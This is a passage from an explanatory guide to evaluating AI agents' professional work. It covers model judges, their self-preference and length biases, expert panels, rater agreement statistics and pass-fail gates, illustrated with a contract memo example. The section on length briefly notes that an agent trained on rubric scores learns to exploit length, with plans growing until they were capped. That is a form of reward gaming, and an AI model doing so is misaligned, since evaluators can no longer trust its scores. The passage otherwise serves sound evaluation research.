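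ProfBench is closer to the work of a law firm or an audit team. Its experts agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them can't explain the judges' lower figures. Tkachenko and colleagues also tried the newer and more expensive GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges, but none was clearly better than GPT-5 mini. Performance also differed widely between fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro F1 was 0.87 in physics but 0.72 in finance and 0.70 in chemistry.

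A judge may still match experts more often than a reader without professional training does. Tkachenko and colleagues re-marked 367 of the criteria by hand and matched the experts 64% of the time, compared with 72.5% for GPT-5 mini. A developer without access to experts therefore gains little by checking the judge's verdicts themselves.

In medicine, the wording of the judging prompt affected the judges' performance. Han and Kim's five judges reached a macro F1 of 0.68 with the benchmark's own criteria and a short request for a verdict, but 0.62 with HealthBench's official grading prompt, which also asks for an explanation. Asking for evidence makes wrong verdicts easier to spot, but it evidently doesn't guarantee better ones.

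### When the judge is stricter than the expert

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had 25 machine-learning experts examine research plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. When the experts said a plan violated a criterion, the three judge models agreed 89% to 98% of the time.

High agreement on violations doesn't by itself show that a judge is accurate, because a judge that fails nearly everything would also agree with nearly every violation. The experts were lenient and usually passed a plan that addressed a criterion imperfectly, so they marked 74% of the criteria as met for the untrained model's plans. The judges had to look for seven kinds of flaw, such as vagueness or needless cost, and could pass a criterion only if they found none. They passed 32% of the criteria for the same model's plans, but on a different set of goals,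 drawn from computer science preprints.

The gap may therefore come from the instructions rather than a difference in ability. A law firm would have the same problem with a memo that mentioned the refund only in a footnote and didn't say who pays it. The judge and a lawyer need the same rule for how complete an answer has to be before anyone compares them.

### Agreement without alignment

When judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be ambiguous. CalibratedRubric's filter drops such criteria. Han and Kim instead tried to repair them without human help.

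The study used three datasets that already had human ratings: 400 news summaries, 1,000 verdicts on health chatbot replies from HealthBench, and 360 replies from ordinary conversations. The five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Opus 5.5 also served as editor, splitting the rubrics for the summaries and conversations into clauses. HealthBench's 34 criteria were used as clauses without changes, bringing the total to 75 clauses.

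The judges first marked a fifth of the material against every clause. The editor then rewrote the 23 clauses the judges disagreed on most, using the disputed cases and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it added examples that all five judges had passed or all five had failed. Finally, the judges scored the rest of the material with both the old and new rubrics.

Almost any rewrite with examples might raise agreement, so Han and Kim added a control in which the editor rewrote, in the same way, another 23 clauses chosen at random from those it had not selected. The whole evaluation took 129,770 requests and cost $237.

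| | Original rubric | Contested clauses rewritten | Random clauses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: judges with one another | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| Summaries: judges with experts | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| Health replies: judges with one another | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| Health replies: judges with doctors | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| Conversations: judges with one another | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
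| Conversations: judges with annotators | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between judges. The measure of agreement with people differs by dataset, so those figures can be compared only within a row.

On the summaries, alpha rose by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092), and the random rewrites produced almost none of this gain. Disagreement between judges therefore revealed which clauses they were reading differently. Agreement with the experts did not detectably change (difference −0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021), though a small improvement or a somewhat larger decline is still possible.

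The editor could not know which reading of a clause the experts had in mind. Suppose a criterion says "the memo deals with the notice duty". Some judges pass any memo that cites clause 12.1, while others also require the date. If the editor requires only the citation, the judges will agree perfectly, but they will all pass a memo that cites the clause and gives the wrong date.

The health replies showed no gain of either kind. Agreement with doctors fell slightly, but not significantly once Han and Kim corrected for running nine tests. This was a weak trial of the method because the editor rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria and had no suitable examples to add. Those 5 criteria covered 15% of the test items. In the conversations, alpha rose by 0.027, less than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for an effect.

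The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, which may have made it easier for most of the panel to read the rewritten clauses the same way. That would help explain why the judges agreed more, but not why the experts' ratings came no closer.

Han and Kim had also planned to have code check suitable clauses, but the editor assigned none of the 75 to code. This is weak evidence against using code, because only four checkers were available. The checkers looked for repeated phrases, cut-off endings, formatting debris and words shared with the source. None could test a notice deadline, which a purpose-built check can do easily.

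The sensible way for a law firm to use the method is to treat the criteria on which the model judges disagree as doubtful, and ask a lawyer what each one means.

### Edits that bring judges closer to people

Huynh and colleagues kept the human ratings fixed and changed what the judge received. For the student essays, they had the judge score each criterion in a separate call and gave it background on the assignment and three sample essays with high, medium and low scores. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose on all 13 criteria. For word choice in one set of essays, tau rose from 0.452 with separate calls alone to 0.554 with the background and samples added.

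Llama's results were mixed, and the additions made it worse on three criteria. The examples barely changed either judge's agreement on the replies to instructions. Those examples came from other instructions with other questions, whereas the sample essays answered the same assignment under the same rubric. For the memo, this suggests showing the judge one passage about a termination period that meets the criterion and one that doesn't, rather than a general selection of good and bad memos.

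Giving a judge examples can also turn correct verdicts into wrong ones. Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini 3 Flash five marked examples for grading chemistry exam answers, and its accuracy over 819 verdicts rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. A small older model that other researchers had trained on these exam questions reached 86.8%, so a firm with thousands of marked memos might get better results by training its own judge.

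According to Huynh and colleagues, splitting a standard into more criteria does not reliably raise agreement between model judges and people. The model judges agreed with people most where people agreed with one another, and rewording the prompt will not remove a real disagreement between experts.

### Self-preference, length and order

A judge may favour its own work even when the criterion is entirely objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models both produce work and judge it. They looked at criteria that a piece of work had failed, and calculated:

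self-preference ratio = false pass rate on the judge's own work / average false pass rate on unrelated models' work

A ratio of 1 means the judge does not favour its own work. If it wrongly passes 10% of the failed criteria in its own work and 5% in the work of others, the ratio is 2.

On programming problems, where code had established which tests each program failed, GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its false passes were rare, but they were heavily concentrated in its own work. Some of that concentration arises because a strong model's mistakes are harder to see. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, on tests that both had failed, and the ratio was still between 5 and 12. On simple formatting rules such as "no commas", most judges had ratios only slightly above 1.

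On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about four points out of 100 too high, relative to how it scored other models' answers. The standard was the majority verdict of five judges, not doctors' ratings. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that describe a fault and on those about communication or emergency referrals. The two Llama models, however, scored their own answers more harshly than other models' answers.

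A judge's bias does not always favour models from its own developer. In ProfBench, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, marked answers by OpenAI's o3 14.5 percentage points lower than the experts did, but answers by xAI's Grok 4 only 0.7 points lower. A developer who used it to choose between o3 and Grok 4 could easily have picked the wrong one.

The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family than the agent, since GPT-5 also favoured other OpenAI models. A vote among judges from several families also helps. On the programming problems, a panel of five cut the ratio for GPT-5's work from 20 to 4. The ratio stayed above 1 partly because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

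Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no less self-preference when they reasoned for longer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found self-preference in reasoning models, but reduced it by rewriting all the answers in one style. This fits Pombal's finding that, on the programming problems, judges favoured their own work only when they recognised it. Rewriting a legal memo could change its meaning, however, so a developer might use the rewritten version only as a test. If the verdict changes with the style, a lawyer should read the original.

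Longer memos legitimately score higher because they cover more points and so meet more criteria. When Wang and colleagues set GPT-5 to write reports about a third longer than usual, its ProfBench score rose by 1.1 points, and when they made the reports about a third shorter, it fell by 3.0. But length also has a harmful effect, because long work is harder to check, and Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference grew with length on the health and programming tasks. An agent trained on rubric scores will learn to exploit both effects. In Goel and colleagues' work, the model's plans grew much longer during training until the researchers capped them at 750 words.

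A word limit in the task keeps memos comparable in length. To test whether irrelevant text affects a judge's verdicts, a developer can take memos that fail a criterion, add a few pages of accurate but unrelated material, and count how many now pass.

The order of two memos can sway a judge that compares them, but this isn't a problem when each call contains only one memo. The order of criteria might matter when they share a call. Huynh and colleagues noticed that on two sets of essays, the judge's agreement with people dropped at the third of four criteria and then recovered. But the third criterion was always language, which also had the lowest agreement when the judge marked it separately, so most of the drop seems to come from the difficulty of judging language. When a judge has to choose among several options, Autorubric shuffles the options by default.

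### Calibrating a judge

A law firm can't predict from published figures how well its language model judge will apply the firm's own criteria. It has to compare the judge's verdicts with a lawyer's.

The developer first runs a quick trial of the judge, writing two short texts for each criterion, one that plainly meets it and one that plainly doesn't. Han and Kim ran a similar trial with 30 invented replies and found the inverted verdict on follow-up questions. They also discovered that one provider's batch service was ignoring the required output format, which simpler tests had missed.

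Next, a lawyer marks a sample of real memos blind, as with the code that checks the notice deadline. The sample needs enough faulty memos to measure how often the judge passes one. A judge that catches every fault in 30 faulty memos could still pass almost 10% of faulty memos in the long run. If the agent rarely makes a particular mistake, the developer can plant it in sound memos. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the developer should report the results for each separately.

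The developer then calculates the rates for each criterion. These invented results are for the four criteria in the Harrow memo that need a judge, with 40 faulty and 60 sound memos for each:

| Criterion | Faulty memos passed | Sound memos failed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the 30% threshold | 2 of 40 | 3 of 60 | Keep, and mark more faulty memos |
| 90 days from receiving notice | 1 of 40 | 2 of 60 | Keep |
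| Client would owe the refund | 3 of 40 | 14 of 60 | Rewrite |
| Immediate termination if Harrow is a Competitor | 12 of 40 | 4 of 60 | Withdraw from the judge |

Overall, the judge passed 18 of 160 faulty memos, or 11%, but it missed 30% of the faults on the last criterion, which is critical. The firm should have a lawyer check that criterion until someone finds a wording that works for the judge. The threshold criterion is also critical. The judge missed 2 of 40 faults there, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%, so the firm needs a larger sample before it relies on the judge.

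The third criterion has the opposite problem. The developer might read the 14 sound memos and find that they use the phrase "repaying advance charges", which the judge didn't accept as a refund. Adding that phrase to the prompt as an example of a refund could fix this. The new prompt then needs testing on fresh memos.

The firm should set its limits for both rates before it sees the results. It should also count the "cannot tell" verdicts, since a judge that returns one for every hard memo will make few errors but save the lawyer little work. The firm can also use the measured rates to correct an agent's overall pass rate for the judge's mistakes.

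All of this has to be repeated when the judge changes. Tkachenko and colleagues had three models mark the same set of answers to HealthBench questions. The average score was 74% with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 68% with GPT-5 mini and 57% with Claude Sonnet 5. A firm that switched judges between two releases of its agent could mistake such a difference for a large drop in quality. The gap between the two agents tested stayed at about three points with every judge, so comparisons between agents are less affected by a change of judge than absolute scores are, provided that the same judge marks both agents.

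Changing a judge's settings can matter as much as changing the model. When Pombal and colleagues switched Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its default setting to low reasoning effort, its accuracy on formatting rules rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56. Recalibrating after such a change takes little work, because the lawyer's marks are still valid and only the judge has to run again.

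The judge should also be checked against new human marks when the agent is updated. In Pombal's experiment, judges had more difficulty detecting the mistakes of better programming models. A judge that caught nearly every fault in last year's memos may miss more in the new version's memos, so a lawyer should mark a batch of these before the firm relies on the judge's earlier detection rates.

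## Panels of experts

One lawyer's marks have so far been the standard for testing code and model judges, but a second lawyer might have marked some of the same memos differently. The developer can measure how often experts disagree by having a panel rate the same work independently before combining their ratings.

### What panels are for

A panel can write assertions, label a sample of work so that a developer can test another checker, or grade finished work.

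Fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals developed the criteria for *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026). Two set the scope, seven specialists wrote the criteria, three checked the evidence, and two settled disputes. They declared any interests in the tested models, related products or the bodies that write guidelines, and nobody with a direct conflict over a criterion made the final decision on that criterion. They matched the wording to the strength of the evidence, so a criterion might call for "suggestive of" where "diagnostic of" would be too strong.

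In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), a panel of three doctors marked answers about patients' records without knowing which model wrote them or what a model judge had decided. The judge matched the panel's majority on 96.2% of the answers (kappa 0.911), which was closer agreement than the doctors had with one another. The majority is easier to match than any one doctor because two doctors can outvote a third's mistake, so this result doesn't mean that the judge was better than a doctor.

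Those who wrote a criterion know what they meant by it, so a labelling panel should include people who didn't write it. Otherwise the panel may agree on a reading that nobody else would get from the words.

Grading finished work costs the most, because the panel must return for every new version of the agent. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared models' work with a human expert's on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Each comparison took over an hour on average, while the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* typically spent less than two minutes on one. To limit this cost, a law firm might have its panel grade only what no other checker can decide, such as whether the memo's view on Harrow being a Competitor is defensible.

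### Choosing the members and keeping them apart

Patwardhan and colleagues required their experts to have at least four years' experience in the occupation, and the average was 14. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

Panelists may need experience in the relevant specialty as well as the profession. For *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three doctors compared the realism of simulated patients in 41 scenarios. One, a gastroenterologist, called 22 of the scenarios "comparable", and most of those were outside gastroenterology. Agreement rose sharply when the researchers looked only at the other 19. A panel on the Harrow memo needs commercial contract lawyers and might also need somebody who knows the haulage software market.

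Panel members should not know who or what produced the work, how a judge marked it, or what their colleagues think. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography study in which wrong suggestions from an AI system roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. A lawyer who sees the judge's verdict of "met" before reading the memo could be swayed in the same way.

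Removing the writers' names from answers may not hide who wrote them. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, asked six British diabetes specialists to rate answers to patients' questions, some written by a chatbot and some by colleagues on the panel. The specialists also guessed the source of each answer and were right in 80.7% of ratings. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' averaged 73. The chatbot scored higher, 4.37 out of 5 against 3.58, but the raters' opinions of chatbots may have affected the scores in either direction.

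In GDPval, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, which are clues to the source of the work. A developer can reduce such clues by setting the same template and word limit for everyone, and can measure what remains by asking the panel to guess the source, as Guo and colleagues did.

### From separate ratings to one answer

A vote suits assertions that are either met or not met, and an odd number of members avoids ties. A mean suits scores, but it can produce a verdict that no member holds. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts scored how well descriptions of AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act. They gave one description of a credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5, for a mean of 3.7. That suggests mild doubt, but two experts had no doubt and the third saw a serious failure.

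Adjudication means that another expert reads the conflicting answers and decides. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) used it to prepare an answer key for 500 questions about 100 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. A senior haematologist first trained four oncologists on the questions, the answer formats and when to abstain. Two of the four then answered each question from the hospital's records, using software that hid their colleagues' answers. They finished before the researchers evaluated any AI system.

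The two oncologists agreed on 326 questions. The haematologist settled another 143, after seeing both answers and the evidence for them, and recorded why the oncologists had differed:

| Reason for the difference | Share of the 143 questions |
|---|---|
| The answers meant the same thing | 39.2% |
| One oncologist made a slip that would not change a clinical decision | 36.4% |
| The answers had different implications for treatment | 8.4% |
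| The question or the record was ambiguous | 7.0% |
| One oncologist abstained | 5.6% |
| Both were right, but one gave more detail | 3.5% |

Only 12 of the 143 differences would have mattered for treatment. Without this record, a developer would know only that the oncologists agreed on 65% of the questions, and might conclude that the oncologists were unreliable when the main problem was the answer format.

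The researchers dropped the remaining 31 questions, 29 of them because both oncologists had abstained. Dropping questions that both experts abstained on makes sense for an answer key, but a developer could keep them for a separate test of whether the agent reports that the record doesn't support an answer.

An adjudicated key can still be wrong. The agent's answers differed from the key on 115 questions. The haematologist reviewed these and found both answers defensible in 39 cases, and the agent right and the key wrong in 11. These 50 cases make up 43% of the agent's apparent errors.

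This kind of review can only raise the agent's score, because nobody looks for questions on which the agent and the key are both wrong. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend also reviewing a random sample of agreements, and keeping the original ratings after adjudication so that readers can see which answers were disputed.

In Moll's main comparison, 33 of the agent's 57 errors were clinically significant, compared with 12 of the oncologists' 64 disagreements. Without a record of severity, the agent would have looked about as reliable as an expert, because it made errors on 12.2% of the questions and the oncologists had disagreed through error or judgment on 13.6%.

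### Disagreement among doctors in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench includes a large set of doctors' verdicts on whether chatbot replies met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 doctors. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply and one criterion, and 94.1% of the cases had verdicts from exactly two doctors. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and 77% of all verdicts were that the reply met the criterion.

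These figures are enough to estimate kappa:

chance agreement = 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646

kappa = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = roughly 0.36

The estimate is approximate because it assumes that every doctor passes 77% of cases. It also counts a case with three or more doctors as a disagreement if even one of them differs.

Doctors can agree more closely on other material. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten doctors judged whether models' answers were correct, and the average kappa between pairs of doctors was 0.612. Doctors may find it easier to agree on whether an answer is correct than on whether a reply to a worried patient is good enough.

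Some of the disagreement seems to come from the task rather than the doctors. In a separate exercise, doctors had labelled some of the HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across the labels:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Doctors disagreed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | |
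| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of disagreement are the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without it. They are 0.39 (28.0 / 72.0) when context is missing and 0.15 (13.2 / 86.8) when there is no uncertainty, so they are about two and a half times as high when context is missing.

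Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference to how much doctors disagreed. Two doctors can easily agree that a reply was right to call the evidence unclear. But if a parent asks about a child's fever without giving the child's age, one doctor may picture a baby and the other a teenager, so they may judge the same reply differently.

Including the missing facts in the task should therefore remove some disagreement, though the study didn't test this by adding them and asking the doctors again. Conversations that lack context may also have criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the reply asks for the right information. The labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so much of it would probably remain.

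For the Harrow memo, the developer should give the panel a description of what Harrow and the customer each sell. If the test is whether the agent notices that this information is missing, the developer should leave it out of the agent's task but tell the panel that the omission is deliberate.

Replacing the harshest or most lenient doctors would have done little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

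### What the 81.8% residual contains

Borgohain and Mariathas also used a statistical model to divide the variation in the verdicts by source. The criterion accounted for 15.8% and the doctor for 2.4%. They call the remaining 81.8% a case-level residual and conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural.

But the model has no term for the case itself, so the 81.8% in the residual mixes real differences between replies with disagreement about the same reply. Even if all the doctors agreed perfectly, some replies would meet a criterion that others failed, and that difference would be part of the residual.

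The disagreement rate allows a rough separation of the two. Verdicts that are "met" 77% of the time have a variance of 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177. When pairs of doctors disagree on 22.5% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, or 0.1125, which is about 64% of the total. The other 36% is variation between cases on which the doctors agree. Subtracting the shares for the doctor and the criterion gives:

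| Part of the residual | Share of all variation |
|---|---|
| Disagreement about the same reply | About 61% |
| Real differences between replies | About 21% |
| Total | About 82% |

Disagreement is still the larger part, but about a quarter of the residual is exactly what a good test should detect.

The 61% also has more than one source. A doctor may hold a settled view about a certain kind of reply, or may have been tired that afternoon. No doctor rated the same case twice, so the data can't separate these sources. Borgohain and Mariathas cite earlier work in which pathologists who saw the same atypical breast biopsy twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. A law firm can check its own panel's consistency by slipping a few memos from an earlier batch into a later one.

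### Lawyers and other professionals

In GDPval, a grader's verdict counts as 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same work:

agreement = 1 − the difference between their verdicts

If one human grader prefers the model's work and another calls a tie, their agreement is scored as 0.5. Agreement between human graders averaged 70.8%. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time.

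Unlike kappa, this measure doesn't correct for chance agreement. Two graders who tossed coins would score 50%, and two who picked at random among win, loss and tie would score 56%, so much of the 70.8% could arise by chance. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's, so it may well fall as agents improve.

Two legal experts agreed only somewhat more often than expected by chance on a narrower question. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo et al., 2026), they read 1,015 passages from French court decisions, each paired with an article of the Civil Code, and judged whether the court was applying the article without naming it. They agreed on 66.6% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.33.

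The material was unusually hard because the researchers kept only pairs that OpenAI's o3 model had marked as applications of the article. The same experts disagreed on only two of 100 pairs that o3 had rejected. A panel's agreement therefore depends heavily on how the developer chose the sample, and any panel will show low agreement on a batch of borderline memos.

A third expert settled the 339 disputed pairs, so a third of the answer key depends on one person's choice between two colleagues' answers. The researchers' best combination of models produced more false alarms on disputed pairs than on the rest (14.3% against 8.4%). Some of those false alarms may be defensible readings that the third expert rejected, so it is worth reporting a checker's accuracy separately for work the panel agreed on and work it disagreed on.

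### What more raters buy

*MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated system for auditing AI agents' medical research skills. A skill is a package of instructions, and sometimes code, that an agent uses. Two experts scored 75 skills from 0 to 100 and placed each on one of four levels, from "reject" to "production ready". The intraclass correlation was 0.300 between the two experts' scores and 0.449 between the system's scores and the experts' consensus, which was usually the mean of their two scores.

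The paper presents this as better than the human baseline, but the evidence is weak. The system's 95% interval, from 0.250 to 0.610, includes the human baseline of 0.300. The two comparisons also have different targets, and the mean of two experts' scores is less noisy than one expert's scores. If one expert's scores have a variance of 1, of which 0.30 reflects real differences between skills, the mean of two has a variance of 0.30 + 0.70 / 2 = 0.65. A third, similar expert would then reach about 0.36 against that mean (2 × 0.30 / 1.65) without being any better than the other two.

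The system did slightly worse than the experts on the four release levels, which matter more to somebody deciding whether to publish a skill. Its weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.215 against the consensus, compared with 0.270 between the experts. The experts rated skill packages rather than work on individual cases, so the study can't show how well such a system would grade a clinical summary.

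The experts chose different levels for 48 of the 75 skills, or 64%. Hou and colleagues resolved these disagreements with a fixed rule, which they call adjudication, and no third expert took part. If the experts were one level apart, they used the level closer to the experts' mean score, and otherwise they used the stricter one. The experts disagreed on all 15 skills for academic writing but on only one of the 15 for designing study protocols. Hou and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the lack of a practice session beforehand.

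A developer who can't raise agreement can still average more ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, predicts the effect:

reliability of the mean of n raters = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater. With five raters and an r of 0.30, the result is 1.5 / 2.2 = 0.68.

| Raters | Reliability of their mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
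| 2 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.79 |

The second rater adds 0.16, while going from five to nine adds only 0.11. Guo and colleagues' ratings follow the same pattern, with a reliability of 0.272 for one clinician and 0.529 for the mean of three. (This isn't independent proof of the formula, because the two statistics are linked by the same algebra.)

When Guo's clinicians rated clinical accuracy, the reliability of a single clinician was only 0.087. By the formula, reaching 0.80 would take 42 clinicians, or three if a clearer question raised one clinician's reliability to 0.60. Narrower questions seem to help. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), criteria written for a particular case gave more consistent results than several broad ratings, such as how well the doctor or AI explained things, although the comparison covered only ten scenarios.

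Published reliability figures often describe the mean of a whole panel. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports reliabilities of 0.748 to 0.940 for the mean of five experts. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that corresponds to about 0.37 to 0.76 for one expert, which is the relevant range for a clinic planning to use only one.

Reliability also depends on how much the work varies. Among the chatbot's answers alone, one of Guo's clinicians had a reliability of 0.154, probably because those answers were more alike in quality than the full set. A firm that compares similar memos from one agent can expect low figures too.

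The formula assumes that new raters are as good as the existing ones and make independent mistakes, which may not be true of nine lawyers who trained at the same firm.

### When a panel splits

Adding raters won't fix a problem with the assertion itself. Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish criteria with a right answer, such as whether a note kept the instruction to seek emergency care, from criteria on which clinicians can reasonably differ, such as whether a note is complete enough. They would adjudicate disagreements about the instruction and preserve disagreements about completeness.

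It isn't always obvious which kind of criterion a panel is looking at, so members should give a reason with each verdict. Suppose two lawyers disagree about a Harrow memo:

| One lawyer | The other lawyer | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the memo because it mentions the refund | Fails it because it doesn't say which fees the refund covers | Rewrite the assertion to say whether the memo must identify the fees |
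| Believes that Harrow sells only accounting software | Has read that Harrow sells route planning | Add a list of Harrow's products to the task |
| Overlooked Amendment 2 | Applied the 30% threshold | Correct the first lawyer's mark and keep the assertion |
| Thinks the services are similar because the same customers buy them | Thinks they differ because they do different jobs | Accept either view if the memo argues for it |

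Only the last disagreement would remain if both lawyers had the same facts and read the assertion the same way. A good test for accepting more than one answer is whether the disagreement would remain under those conditions.

The French court passages look more like a case for rewriting. One expert saw an application of the law in 67% of the pairs and the other in 50%, which suggests that they used different thresholds. In 43% of the disputed pairs, the third expert decided that the passage only stated facts or a party's claims. A written rule for telling these apart from the court's own reasoning, with a few examples, might have prevented many of the disputes.

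Finance offers a clear case for accepting several answers. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) graded professional analysts' valuations of the same companies against each other, treating one analyst's valuation as the answer key each time. The median score was 0.33 out of 1. Pairs of analysts agreed 66% of the time on the risk-free interest rate, which they can largely read off the market, but only 13% of the time on the company's cost of capital, which takes more judgment.

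Loosening the tolerances didn't solve the problem. Even at four times the usual tolerance, a third of the pairs scored below 0.70, and at that level the test would accept a share price 40% too high.

Lu and colleagues instead built a benchmark in which code checks whatever has one right answer, such as whether the balance sheet balances. For the cost of capital, the benchmark accepts a range based on how far analysts differ and on what is usual in the industry. The scoring still separates strong work from weak, with senior analysts averaging 88.3 out of 100, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. But a range drawn from practice can include mistakes common in the profession, so an expert should review its limits.

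A legal opinion has no numerical range, but the developer can list the positions panel members defended and the facts each position has to account for. If five lawyers split three to two on whether Harrow is a Competitor, using the majority view as the answer key would fail every memo that sided with the other two. The split also shows that the client faces a real risk of dispute, which the developer can turn into an assertion for a model judge to check: "The memo does not treat whether Harrow is a Competitor as settled."

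## Combining checks into one verdict

A law firm has to use the verdicts of code, judges and panels to decide both whether a particular memo can go to the client and whether the agent that wrote it is reliable enough to use.

### Code, then judges, then experts

Anthropic recommends checking with code wherever code can decide, with a model where it can't, and with people sparingly. Running checks in that order also saves money when a firm reviews a single memo. If code finds the wrong notice date in a Harrow memo, the memo can't go out, so the firm needn't pay for a model or a person to read it. During development it still makes sense to run every check, because the memo may also omit the refund and the developer will want to fix both errors.

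When the code checks run first, the judge receives only the memos that passed them, and these contain fewer obvious faults than the agent's work as a whole. The sample the lawyer uses to measure the judge's errors should therefore come from those memos too.

Experts then review the criteria on which judges disagree, those a judge couldn't decide, and the critical ones that no judge has proved able to check. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) treats such referrals as a trade-off between the remaining risk, the cost of a review and the reviewers' capacity. For example, if an audit report has a 2% chance of containing an error that would cost $100,000, the expected loss is $2,000. A $400 review is worthwhile if the reviewer would catch at least one in five such errors. Lonkar also recommends that the firm record how often reviewers accept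 a machine's error or change a correct answer.

### Gates that no score can offset

A gate is an assertion that the work must meet to pass, however good the rest is. Gates apply the veto used in rubrics to every kind of checker, so a memo that a judge scored at 95% can still fail if code finds a wrong date in it.

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested 16 models on 223 professional tasks in which the obvious reading of the problem is wrong. In one, a manager wants a performance plan for an employee who turns out to be a protected whistleblower. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero, and the best model met all the mandatory criteria on only 27.9% of tasks. Answers that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria, so a weighted mean would have given them substantial credit for polished work on the wrong problem.

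A gate can also catch errors that a rubric doesn't cover. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 413 legal research questions and required each answer to meet every rubric criterion and pass a separate gate that checked its sources. In 4.3% of runs, the answer met every criterion but failed because a cited web address was invalid or led to the wrong authority.

Some developers use a ceiling instead of a zero. Lu and colleagues cap the score of a financial model that has a structural failure, so one that would have scored 60 gets 40. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which describes a tool for finding failures in transcripts, limits the weighted average to the lowest score on any critical check. Ceilings are useful during development because they still distinguish a poor agent from a worse one. For a release decision, it seems clearer to keep gates out of the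 score. *DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage professional projects, does this by giving its fatal gates a weight of zero and checking them separately.

Like vetoes, gates should be few, and they need reliable checkers. In Lu's benchmark, code decides every gate. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a different safeguard and makes a pass depend only on the criteria marked "crux" or "critical". The weighted score of the remaining criteria can then rank the work that passes the gates, or enforce a minimum quality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting these minimums before test runs begin, which makes it harder to lower one for a version that somebody already wants to release.

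### When a checker can't decide

If a judge may return "cannot tell", the developer needs a rule for counting those verdicts in the agent's pass rate. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, counts a run with an undecided criterion as not passing. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) leaves such runs unscored. If 70 of 100 memos pass, 20 fail and 10 remain undecided, the first rule gives a pass rate of 70% and the second gives 78%. Leaving out the undecided memos inflates the pass rate if they are the hardest ones, so the developer should at least report how many there are. The choice made little difference in *CoworkerBench*, because only 53 of 6,000 runs ended without a grade.

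### Twenty checks that must all pass

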